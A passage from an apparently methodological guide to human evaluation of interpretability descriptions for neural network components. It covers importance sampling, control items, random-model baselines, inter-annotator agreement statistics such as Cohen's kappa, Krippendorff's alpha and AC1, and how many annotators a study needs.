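As a simplified example of how the weights work, suppose that SigLIP's part of the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 promising images, which include all 50 lizards. Of 180 draws, about 145 will come from the promising images and 35 from the other 49,000. On average, about 7.2 draws will show a lizard, compared with 0.18 under uniform sampling. The raw share of lizards in the sample is therefore 4%, which is 40 times too high. Applying each promising image's weight of about 0.025 gives 7.2 × 0.025 / 180, or 0.1%, which is the correct share.

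The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, including an image of a lizard that SigLIP failed to recognise. It also keeps q_i from falling below a fifth of 1/N, so no weight can exceed 5. Poor SigLIP scores therefore make the estimate noisier but don't bias it towards those scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues needed about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. In the 2025 version, they had reported a reduction of about 30 times, so the later, lower figure is the safer one for planning a study. Both figures come from vision neurons and concepts that SigLIP can often recognise, and they may not hold for text. The 2025 version also tried sampling on activations alone, with probabilities roughly proportional to ā_i². This did worse than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling, and it suits components for which there is no easily obtained guess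 at the labels.

The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two vision models, with descriptions from five methods. For each neuron and description, three raters labelled 180 images, at a cost of $2.16. A separate method combined the ratings to reduce the effect of raters' errors. Even the best description method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2, a little below the imaginary weekday latent's, whose top 20 passages all fitted its description. Rating errors that remained after the ratings were combined may explain some of the shortfall.

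Linear Explanations, which ranked first, was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two newer methods that use large language models, MAIA and DnD, did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those two methods focus on highly activating inputs and so produce descriptions that are too specific. Raters who saw only highly activating inputs would have had little chance of noticing this problem.

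### Inputs that should activate the component

A component's sensitivity is the share of matching inputs that activate it. For the weekday latent, this is 80 out of 400, or 20%. Paulo and Belrose point out that a bad explanation score may be due to the description rather than the latent, and the same is true of sensitivity measured through a written description. If the latent actually responds to "weekdays in appointment reminders", it shouldn't be expected to activate on a weekday in a novel.

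Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a latent's sensitivity without using a description of it. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate it, 10 of them from its top activations, and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

Tian and colleagues applied this to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents they tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability, so their activating texts made good sense. Yet 82 of these (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth. They call this "many", which is debatable because the other 94% did better. But an annotator who saw only activating texts could not have identified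 the 82.

With only 10 new texts per latent, luck could account for some of the 82. A latent that responds to 70% of such texts in the long run has a 15% chance of responding to five or fewer out of 10. It has only a 0.2% chance of responding to two or fewer, so luck is much less likely to explain the 23. The results also cover a minority of the dictionary. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, after dropping those that activated too rarely and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own texts. They acknowledge that this filtering may favour simpler latents.

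A human study should include some inputs that match the description but do not activate the component, if any exist. The researcher can search a dataset for them or generate them. Annotators should then judge whether each input matches the description, without being told whether it activated the component.

### Control items

People readily find patterns, even in noise, so a study needs to measure how often its annotators find one where there is none. It can do this with negative controls, which are items that look like the real ones but contain no pattern.

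Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, used human annotators to study attention weights. For each of two tasks, the researchers took 100 samples with the real weights and 100 with the weights randomly permuted among the words, and shuffled the 200 together. Annotators decided whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction.

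| Task | Real weights judged meaningful | Permuted weights judged meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 84% | 12% |
| Questions about short stories (babI) | 98.5% | 22% |

The permuted controls show that annotators were selective about which sets of three words they called relevant. The 22% for babI may not reflect leniency, because in a very short text a random shuffle sometimes puts a high weight on a relevant word. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was also high, at 0.84 for the reviews and 0.82 for the stories.

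Vashishth and colleagues also ran the models with the permuted weights. Accuracy fell from 91% to 84% on the reviews and from 98% to 24% on the stories. The weights in the review model therefore looked meaningful to people even though its predictions mostly did not depend on them. Even perfect agreement between annotators would not have revealed this, because agreement measures whether labels are reliable, not whether the conclusions drawn from them are valid.

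Positive controls are items that definitely contain something to find, so they show how often annotators miss it. Tian and colleagues used both positive and negative controls to check their generated texts. Annotators saw several texts that activate a latent, plus one new text, and rated how closely the new one resembled the rest. The new text was either a generated text that had failed to activate the latent (62 items), another text that did activate it (24) or a text generated for some other latent (16). The annotators didn't know which.

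Raters labeled 79% of the generated texts "indistinguishable" from the activating ones. That figure would be hard to interpret alone, but the genuinely activating texts reached only 83%, so 79% is close to the best anyone could expect. Raters judged all 16 texts for other latents unrelated or weakly related. The samples are small, though. The Wilson interval for the 83% runs from 64% to 93%, and zero errors in 16 negative controls is compatible with a true error rate of up to 19%. With 40 error-free negative controls, that upper bound would fall to 9%.

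With both kinds of control, a researcher can correct the headline figure. If annotators find a pattern in a share y of the real items, f of the negative controls and s of the positive ones, an estimate of the true share is

$$\frac{y-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose annotators see a pattern in 60% of real heads, 25% of scrambled heads and 95% of heads with a planted pattern. The estimated share of real heads that have a pattern is then (0.60 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25), or 50%. This assumes that annotators treat the controls as they treat real items, so a planted pattern should be about as hard to spot as a real one. An obvious one, such as a list of countries and capitals, would overstate how often annotators spot real patterns.

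Scrambling has to destroy whatever the study counts as a pattern. In a study like MAPS, shuffling the output tokens among the 30 lines isn't enough, because a head that maps everything to numbers also counts as having a pattern, and its outputs would still be numbers after shuffling. Taking each of the 30 lines from a different head would be a better control. To test descriptions instead of patterns, the researcher can pair one head's lines with another head's description.

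Controls work only if annotators can't recognise them, so they should match the real items in length, layout and highlighting, and the two should be mixed in random order. Annotators also shouldn't know which method produced a description, which model a component came from, or how strong an activation was, since they'll probably be more forgiving of a misfit if they know the activation was weak. If annotators judge both whether there is a pattern and whether a description is right, they should answer the first question before seeing the description, because the description can influence what they see.

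### Untrained models as a baseline

Scrambled items test the annotators, but they can't show whether a clear pattern reflects anything the model learned, because some patterns come from the text itself. For example, a latent that activates on every occurrence of the word "nature" is easy to describe, but an autoencoder can find one even in a transformer with random parameters.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each latent. A language model then tried to use the explanation to tell correctly highlighted examples from incorrectly highlighted ones.

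In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the representation of each input token with fresh noise, so the overlap wasn't because the test gives everything a high score. The latents from random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. An average score doesn't show that difference, and Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines.

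They cite *Towards Monosemanticity* as a case in which automated scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The results in that paper's appendix are more mixed. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the result. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted activations from explanations, the median score was higher for the shuffled model, which had many latents that fired on a single token. When Claude predicted which next tokens a latent promotes, the shuffled model scored about 50%, which is chance, and the trained one scored 74%.

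The human scores also favoured the trained model, partly because the rubric gave points for sensible effects on the next token and the shuffled latents had none. Annotators who see only activating text do not see these effects, and might well rate a single-token latent from a random model as highly as any latent from a trained one. Researchers can guard against this by showing annotators how each component affects the output, and can measure the problem by including some components from an untrained copy of the model.

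## Which agreement statistic fits which question

Controls show whether annotators see patterns that aren't there, but not whether other annotators would have given the same answers. To find that out, at least two people must label the same items independently, and the researcher must summarise how well their labels match. Several statistics do this, and they can give very different values for the same labels, mostly because they define chance agreement differently.

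### Two annotators and 100 heads

Suppose that annotators A and B each decide whether 100 attention heads show a pattern.

| | B: pattern | B: no pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pattern | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| A: no pattern | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Observed agreement, P_o, is the share of heads with matching labels, here (85 + 3)/100 = 0.88. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains why this figure isn't comparable between studies. People who pick labels at random agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is much more common than the others.

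Most agreement coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, P_e, and divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

$$\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate P_e.

In Cohen's kappa, chance means that each annotator hands out labels without looking at the heads, but in the same proportions as before:

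$$P_e=\sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk}$$

Here p_Ak is the share of heads to which A gives label k, and p_Bk is the same for B. In the example, P_e is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or 0.27.

Scott's pi pools the two annotators' labels and uses one set of proportions for both:

$$P_e=\sum_k p_k^2$$

where p_k is label k's share of all 200 labels. Because A and B both found a pattern in 91 heads, pi is also 0.27.

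The two coefficients differ when one annotator is stricter. If A had found a pattern in all 12 disputed heads and B in none, observed agreement would still be 0.88 and pi 0.27, but kappa would rise to 0.30. Kappa's chance agreement falls when the annotators' proportions differ, so a systematic difference in strictness raises the coefficient. Artstein and Poesio note that pi can never exceed kappa. Pi is probably the better choice for a study of whether other people would produce the same labels, because a difference in strictness counts as disagreement for that purpose.

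### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For plain categories, observed disagreement D_o is the share of heads with different labels, 0.12 in the example. Expected disagreement D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 200 differ. Krippendorff's definition draws them without putting the first one back, and with two annotators and no missing labels this is the only difference from Scott's pi. With n items, it makes D_e larger by a factor of 2n/(2n − 1), so

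$$\alpha=\pi+\frac{1-\pi}{2n}$$

For the 100 heads, alpha is 0.267 + 0.733/200, or 0.271. It is Scott's pi with a small-sample correction.

For two annotators with no missing labels, nominal alpha is often close to Cohen's kappa, but the two are not mathematically equivalent, contrary to what James writes. If A is the more lenient annotator on all 12 disputed heads, kappa is 0.298 and alpha is still 0.271. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341, which makes alpha 0.344. In a larger sample, alpha moves closer to pi, but any gap between pi and kappa remains.

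The same formula shows that alpha and kappa are about equally sensitive to imbalanced labels when two annotators give yes/no labels. This casts doubt on an entry in James's guide to choosing a metric, which rates alpha as moderately sensitive and kappa as highly sensitive.

Alpha's main advantages are that it allows for missing labels and for degrees of disagreement. When some labels are missing, the calculation uses the pairs of labels that exist. Each head counts in proportion to its number of labels, and a head with only one label drops out because it has no pairs. When answers can differ by degree, the researcher replaces "same or different" with a distance between labels, such as the squared difference between two scores.

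### How the same 88% gives 0.27 or 0.76

Now suppose that A and B both find a pattern in 44 heads, both find none in 44, and disagree on the other 12, with each finding a pattern in 6 of them. Observed agreement is still 0.88. But each annotator now uses each label half the time, so P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.76.

Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreements. A and B disagree on 12 heads in both samples. Chance would produce 50 disagreements in the even sample but only 16.4 in the lopsided one, which leaves much less room to improve on chance.

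A and B could be just as accurate in one sample as in the other. Suppose each independently misjudges 6.4% of heads, whether or not the head has a pattern. If 50 of the 100 heads have one, the expected counts are 44 where both say yes, 44 where both say no, and 6 for each kind of disagreement. If 97 have one, the counts are 85, 3, 6 and 6. Kappa falls from 0.76 to 0.27 only because the sample changed. This prevalence effect is why kappas from samples with different label shares aren't comparable.

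The low kappa reflects a real problem in the lopsided sample, although *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) lists high agreement with low kappa among the coefficient's "paradoxes" and describes the resulting estimates as biased. The "no pattern" labels are poor. A gives this label to nine heads, of which about six do have a pattern, and B agrees on only three. Anyone who used A's labels to study heads without patterns would mostly be studying heads that have one.

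Agreement on each label shows this directly. For any label, it is twice the number of heads on which both annotators used the label, divided by the total number of times they used it:

| | Lopsided sample | Even sample |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on "pattern" | 170/182 = 93% | 88/100 = 88% |
| Agreement on "no pattern" | 6/18 = 33% | 88/100 = 88% |

These two percentages are easier to understand than kappa, and they show which label is causing the trouble.

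Statisticians have argued about the prevalence effect for decades. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites both "The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter" and "When to use Cohen's κ, if ever".

### The case for and against AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative that avoids the paradox. It uses the same general formula, but with

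$$P_e=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

where q is the number of categories and p_k is label k's share of all labels. For the lopsided sample, P_e is 0.164 and AC1 is 0.86. For the even sample, P_e is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa.

In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet argues that kappa subtracts too much for chance because its P_e treats every label as a potential guess. In Gwet's view, annotators recognise the textbook cases and guess only on the hard ones, so only the hard ones can produce agreement by chance. AC1's P_e multiplies an estimate of how often annotators guess by 1/q, the probability that two guesses match when there are q categories. In one of Gwet's examples, two clinicians sort back-pain patients into three syndromes and agree on 65% of them. Kappa is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.53.

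The argument about textbook cases is reasonable. Most heads that map countries to capitals are not a matter of guesswork. The weak point is how AC1 estimates the amount of guessing, because the estimate depends only on the label shares:

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{1-1/q}$$

For the lopsided sample, this gives 33%. For the even sample, it gives 100%, which would mean that A and B guessed on every head, even though they agreed on 88 of them. It would still give 100% if they had agreed on all 100 heads, judging that 50 had a pattern and 50 did not.

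AC1 can also be high when the labels contain no information. Suppose A and B never look at the heads and each answers "pattern" at random 91% of the time. They will agree on about 84% of the heads. Kappa will be about 0, but AC1 will be about 0.80. The 0.86 from annotators who did look is only about 0.06 higher.

Unused categories raise AC1 too. If the form for the even sample had offered "unsure" as a third option and nobody had chosen it, AC1 would have been 0.84 instead of 0.76. Kappa, pi and alpha would not have changed.

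Graduate students surely do look at the heads, as Gwet could point out, but they can look carefully and still be unable to tell a head with a pattern from one without. Reporting AC1 alongside kappa helps show when a low kappa comes from lopsided labels, but AC1 shouldn't replace kappa in a study that claims its annotators can make this distinction. A better remedy is to include more heads without patterns (negative controls), which gives annotators a chance to show that they can.

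### Fleiss' kappa and the MARCH study

With three or more annotators, some may agree on a head while others don't. Fleiss' kappa therefore counts pairs. If m annotators label each item and n_ik of them give item i the label k, agreement on that item is

$$P_i=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

When three annotators split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so P_i is 1/3. The average of P_i over all items replaces P_o, and P_e is again the sum of the squared label shares. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, as *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) points out.

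*MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of the prevalence effect. MARCH is a set of test questions that require several steps of reasoning and have more than one reading. Annotators checked 60 of them against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the question was really ambiguous.

| What annotators judged | Mean agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the question is ambiguous | 0.978 | 0.589 |
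| Whether the answer is informative | 0.978 | 0.907 |
| Whether the long answer matches the short ones | 0.989 | −0.006 |

For the ambiguity judgement, the published figures are consistent with three labels on each of 60 questions, with 57 questions receiving three yeses, one receiving three noes, and two splitting two to one in favour of yes. Chance agreement is then 0.946, which gives the reported kappa of 0.59. Changing the one unanimous no to a unanimous yes would leave mean agreement at 0.978 but lower kappa to −0.01, so the reported kappa depends on that one question. For informativeness, the same mean agreement with a kappa of 0.907 implies chance agreement of only 0.76, so the labels must have been much more varied.

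The figures for the long answers are consistent with 179 yeses and one no. Park and colleagues attribute the negative kappa to prevalence rather than genuine disagreement, and they are right that the annotators hardly disagreed. But a sample with almost no bad long answers can't show whether the annotators would have recognised one.

The paper's main text reports different kappas, 0.92 for ambiguity and 0.95 for long answers, for what appear to be the same judgements. The two sets can't both describe the same labels. It is also unclear how many people labelled each question. Park and colleagues say they used five annotators, but one non-unanimous question out of 60 would then give a mean agreement of 0.990 or 0.993, whereas three labels per question would give 0.989. A table of label counts would have settled both matters.

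### Ordered ratings and numerical scores

Suppose that A and B also rate GPT-4o's descriptions of the 85 heads in which they both saw a pattern.

| | B: accurate | B: partly correct | B: poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate | 50 | 9 | 0 |
| A: partly correct | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| A: poor | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Observed agreement is 65/85, or 76%, and ordinary kappa is 0.48. But all 20 disagreements are between neighbouring ratings, and ordinary kappa treats "accurate" against "partly correct" as just as bad as "accurate" against "poor". Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements count for more:

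$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here o_ij is the share of heads that A rates i and B rates j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance, calculated as for Cohen's kappa. The weight w_ij is the number of steps between the two ratings (linear weights) or that number squared (quadratic weights). Linear weights give 0.54 and quadratic weights 0.64. Researchers should choose the weights before seeing the labels, since the same ratings can produce any of these three values.

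Quadratic weights can also hide poor performance on a middle category. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, a study of automated exam scoring, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) had people and language models decide whether a pupil's answer contained a direct paraphrase of a given statement (2), a partial one (1) or none (0). On science answers, GPT-4.1-mini's quadratic weighted kappa with the human annotators' majority label was 0.89, but its F1 score for label 1 was only about 0.2. That score combines the share of partial paraphrases the model found with the share of its "partial" labels that were correct. A mistake about the middle label is never more than one step off, so quadratic weights penalize it only lightly.

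For scores on a scale such as 0 to 100, the usual choice is an intraclass correlation, the statistic that also measures how alike several items from one component are. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{annotators}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The annotator term is the variance due to some people generally giving higher scores than others. The formula includes no assumption that annotators guess. An ICC of 0 means that the items don't differ consistently and all the variation comes from the annotators and from noise.

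James distinguishes six versions. The one above measures absolute agreement, while another measures consistency and leaves out the annotator term. If A scores five latents 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and B scores them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, consistency is 1 but absolute agreement is 0.36. Consistency is enough for ranking latents, or for comparing two methods if every annotator scores both. A claim that latents score 60 on average needs absolute agreement, because with B alone the average would have been 30. Some versions describe one person's scores and others describe the average over several people. The average is more reliable, so a paper should name the version it used.

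### Several roles and free-text descriptions

Some heads do more than one thing. Elhelo and Geva tested heads for 20 operations in four categories, such as translation and knowledge. Among the GPT-2 xl heads that performed at least one operation, 38% performed operations from more than one category. Their annotators could assign only the category of the most prominent pattern, so two annotators can disagree about a head even when both have correctly identified something it does.

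If annotators may choose several roles, the researcher can use alpha with a distance between sets of labels. A common choice is 1 minus the ratio of shared labels to distinct labels across the two sets. If A chooses "semantic" and "language" and B chooses only "semantic", they share one label out of two, so the distance is 0.5. D_o is the average distance between label sets for the same head, and D_e is the average over all pairs of label sets in the pool. A simpler alternative is to treat each role as a separate yes/no question and calculate kappa for each. This shows which roles the annotators disagree on, but kappa for rare roles is subject to the prevalence effect.

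Measuring agreement between free-text descriptions requires deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. Other people can judge this without knowing which pairs of descriptions belong to the same head. Suppose they accept 70% of the pairs written for the same head and 10% of the pairs written for different heads. D_o is then 0.30, D_e is 0.90, and agreement is 1 − 0.30/0.90, or 0.67. The pairs from different heads are needed because descriptions such as "related words" would match nearly anything. A computed text similarity can replace the human judges, but James warns that the choice of distance affects both the result and what it means.

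| What annotators provide | Suitable statistic | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern or no pattern | Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for more, plus agreement on each label | Lopsided labels; AC1 only as an additional figure |
| Ordered quality ratings | Weighted kappa for two annotators, alpha with an ordinal distance for more | Choosing the weights after seeing the labels |
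| Scores from 0 to 100 | Intraclass correlation | Absolute agreement or consistency |
| One role category per head | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha, plus agreement on each category | Heads with several roles |
| Several roles per head | Alpha with a set distance, or kappa for each role | Rare roles |
| Free-text descriptions | Alpha with a judged or computed distance | Vague descriptions that match many heads |
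| Any of these with missing labels | Alpha with the matching distance | Annotators who skip the hard heads |

Krippendorff's alpha can be computed when labels are missing, but it doesn't correct for the reason they are missing. If annotators skip the attention heads that confuse them, alpha measures agreement only on the heads that don't confuse them.

### Conditional questions

Some studies create missing labels by design. Elhelo and Geva, for example, asked a student about the description and the category only if the student had seen a pattern.

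In the example of 100 heads, A and B each saw a pattern in 91, but only 85 heads have two ratings (assuming that GPT-4o described a pattern in all of them). The 12 heads on which they split have only one rating each, so the 76% agreement on ratings excludes them. These heads are probably among the hardest to judge, since A and B disagreed on whether there was anything to describe. The 76% therefore measures agreement on the easier heads.

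If A and B had also rated the 12 split heads, their agreement would have been between 67% (65 of 97) and 79% (77 of 97), most likely a little below 76%. They gave identical answers to both questions on only 68 of the 100 heads (the 65 with matching ratings and the 3 in which neither saw a pattern).

When the hard heads drop out, kappa may fall even as observed agreement rises. This can happen if those heads would have received most of the low ratings, because the remaining ratings are then more lopsided. Comparisons between groups of annotators also become less reliable, since a strict group will rate only the clearest heads and may agree better about the descriptions for that reason alone.

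The simplest solution is to have every annotator rate every description, at least for a random subset of heads. Where that makes no sense, the paper should report the agreement, the number of heads with two ratings, and the share of all heads on which the complete answers matched.

Combining questions on a form can also inflate agreement. Each of the four options in Elhelo and Geva's first question also records whether GPT-4o described a pattern. The students could read that off, so they could hardly disagree about it. Suppose that two students each toss a coin to decide whether they see a pattern, and that GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads, its overall rate in the two models. The students will agree half the time. With four options, the label shares are 31%, 31%, 19% and 19%, so P_e is 0.26 and kappa is 0.32, even though both students answered at random. If the researcher first reduces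 the four options to "saw a pattern" and "saw none", kappa is 0.

### Samples balanced by label

Researchers sometimes balance a sample so that rare labels appear often enough to study, which changes prevalence and therefore kappa. Suppose that 97% of a model's heads have a pattern and that each annotator misjudges 6.4% of heads, as before. A random sample will give a kappa of about 0.27. A sample of 50 heads with the pattern and 50 without it will give 0.76.

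Both figures are correct. The 0.76 measures how well annotators can tell the two kinds of heads apart when both are common, and the 0.27 measures how reliable the labels would be if the same annotators labelled the whole model. To get the 0.27 from the balanced sample, the researcher weights the 50 heads with a pattern to 97% of the total and the other 50 to 3%, then recalculates P_o and P_e. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which heads have a pattern, so the researcher has to balance the sample on something else, such as GPT-4o's answer.

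Kim and colleagues did this in their exam-scoring study. For each of three subject areas, they took 50 pairs of a pupil's answer and a statement, balanced across the three labels that GPT-4.1-mini had assigned. Seven people labelled every pair. In the full data, most pairs contain no paraphrase. After weighting, the annotators' majority label was 0 for 70% to 86% of pairs, depending on the subject area.

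They corrected for the balancing with a reweighted bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, with replacement, calculates the coefficient, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the reweighted version, an item's chance of being drawn depends on how common its kind is in the full data. GPT-4.1-mini gave label 0 to 80% of the science pairs, but these made up only a third of the sample, so each should be about 2.4 times as likely to be drawn as in an ordinary bootstrap. Pairs with label 2 made up 8% of the full data, so each should be about a quarter as likely.

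The method makes the coefficient apply to the full data but also makes it less precise. For science, about 40 of every 50 draws would come from the 17 or so pairs that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled 0, so the sample would carry about as much information as 26 equally weighted pairs.

Kim and colleagues report 95% intervals for Krippendorff's alpha of 0.718 to 0.723 for science, 0.696 to 0.700 for informational texts and 0.672 to 0.680 for literature. These are surprisingly narrow for 50 pairs per area. Replacing one unanimous pair with one that split four to three would lower alpha for science by about 0.04 (calculated on unordered labels), or seven times the width of its interval. The intervals may describe the average of many bootstrap results rather than their spread. The alphas may well be sound, but with so few pairs, the differences between areas are too small to mean much.

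## How many annotators are needed

Geva and colleagues had one graduate student read each key, while Kim and colleagues had seven people label every pair. Both numbers can be reasonable, because the right one depends on what the labels are for. A study may aim to estimate the share of heads that show a pattern, to label each head correctly, or to measure agreement. These aims require quite different designs, even with the same budget.

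### Estimating a share of heads

If every annotator labels every head in a random sample, the variance of the estimated share is

$$\frac{V(\text{heads})}{n}+\frac{V(\text{annotators})}{k}+\frac{V(\text{residual})}{nk}$$

for n heads and k annotators. The three variances are those in the intraclass correlation, where V(annotators) reflects differences in strictness and V(residual) covers everything else, such as a slip of attention or one annotator's knowledge of Italian. The square root of the total is the standard error.

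Suppose the three variances are 0.15, 0.01 and 0.08. Their sum, 0.24, is the variance of a yes/no label when 60% of the answers are yes. An annotator variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so it would be normal for one person to see a pattern in 50% of the heads and another in 70% of the same heads. The researcher can collect 690 labels, enough for five people to label 138 heads each.

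| Design | Heads term | Annotators term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 heads, 2 annotators | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 | 0.075 |
| 138 heads, 5 annotators | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 | 0.057 |
| 69 heads, 10 annotators | 0.0022 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.057 |
| 690 heads split among 5 annotators | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 | 0.048 |

Of the three designs in which every annotator labels every head, the one with the most heads does worst. About 90% of its variance comes from having only two annotators, and adding heads can't reduce that part. Even if they labelled all 1,024 heads of Pythia 6.9B, the standard error would be about 7 points.

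The best number of annotators for a budget of B labels is roughly

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{B\;V(\text{annotators})}{V(\text{heads})}}$$

which is 6.8 here. Seven people labelling 99 heads each would bring the standard error down to 0.055, so anything from five to ten annotators is about equally good.

Splitting the heads among the five annotators gives the most precise estimate of the share, because they cover five times as many heads as they would if everyone labeled the same ones. If the researcher assigns the heads at random, comparing the annotators' rates will also reveal anyone who is unusually strict. But no two people label the same head, so the study can't estimate how well they agree on which heads to pick.

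A shared subset solves this with little loss of precision. All five annotators could label the same 50 heads (250 labels) and divide another 440 among themselves, 88 each. If each of the 490 heads counts once in the average, the standard error is 0.050, compared with 0.048 from splitting everything. The researcher should choose the shared heads at random and mix them in with the others, so that nobody labels them more carefully.

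The workload should also be equal. If one of the five annotators does 60% of the labelling and the others do 10% each, the annotators term is V(annotators) multiplied by 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40 instead of 0.20, the same as if 2.5 annotators shared the work equally.

### When the annotators term can be dropped

Papers usually leave out the annotators term without mentioning it. For example, the margin of about five points on the MAPS paper's 80% accounts only for the sampling of heads. If the five students' rates varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, including that variation would raise the margin to about 10 points.

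The term for variation between annotators can be left out if the claim is only about the people who took part. For 345 heads and two annotators, this lowers the standard error from 0.075 to 0.023. The result is then only that these two people saw a pattern in about 60% of the heads, which is a narrower claim than most readers want.

It is also mostly justified when each annotator judges equal numbers of items from two methods, as in the comparison of gated and baseline autoencoders, because differences in strictness between annotators then cancel out. Some annotators may still favour one method more than others do.

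The annotators term is hard to estimate with few annotators, but that is not a reason to drop it. Two annotators provide only a single difference from which to estimate how much people vary. Even with five, the usual multiplier of 1.96 makes the interval too narrow when the annotators term dominates. A multiplier of about 2.8, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, is safer.

### Labelling each head correctly

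A researcher who wants to pick particular heads for further experiments, or to build a reference set, needs several labels per head. Errors on individual heads partly cancel out in an overall share, but not when each head's label is used on its own.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k annotators:

$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Here r is the reliability of one person's label, measured by the intraclass correlation. In the example above, r is 0.15/0.24, or 0.625. For yes/no labels in a large sample, Scott's pi nearly equals r. Two annotators in the example would agree on 82% of the heads, compared with 52% by chance, so pi is also 0.625.

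| Reliability of one annotator | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a study needs ten annotators if r is 0.3 but four if r is 0.5. If better instructions raised r from 0.3 to 0.5, the study would need less than half as many labels.

The formula assumes that new annotators are about as good as the existing ones and that their errors are unrelated. It applies to averages, such as "four out of five saw a pattern", but not exactly to majority votes. The average of ten annotators can have an R_k of 0.81 even if each of them labels rather poorly, so a paper that reports R_k should also report r.

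### Majority votes

Many studies take the majority answer as the correct one. To find out how often crowd workers are wrong, Oikarinen and colleagues had nine workers label each of 300 images and compared the answers with the dataset's own labels. This is where their error rate of 13% comes from. If each of three workers is wrong 13% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

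$$3(0.13)^2(0.87)+(0.13)^3=0.046$$

Majority voting reduces the error rate from 13% with one worker to 4.6% with three and 1.8% with five. An even number of workers can tie, and Oikarinen and colleagues count a tie as "absent", so two workers together would miss a concept 24% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some images or heads are harder than others. Suppose annotators are wrong 45% of the time on a fifth of the heads and 5% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is still 13%, but the majority of three is now wrong on 9.1% of heads and the majority of five on 8.2%. Extra annotators correct most of the errors on easy heads, where errors were already rare, but few of those on hard heads. If most people misread a head in the same way, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

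It makes sense to collect labels in stages. Two people can label every head, and further annotators can label only the heads where the first two disagree. The extra labels shouldn't enter the agreement statistic in the usual way, since they cover only difficult heads.

### Bayesian aggregation

A majority vote also doesn't account for how common the label is. Suppose that 10 images out of 1,000 show a lizard and three workers label each image. The majority will find nine or ten of the lizards, but it will also report a lizard in about 46 of the other 990 images, so most of its lizard reports will be false positives.

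Oikarinen and colleagues deal with this by calculating the probability that the concept is present, given the answers. If a of m workers say yes, each worker's error rate is η, and the probability before anyone answers is β, this is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}+(1-\beta)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

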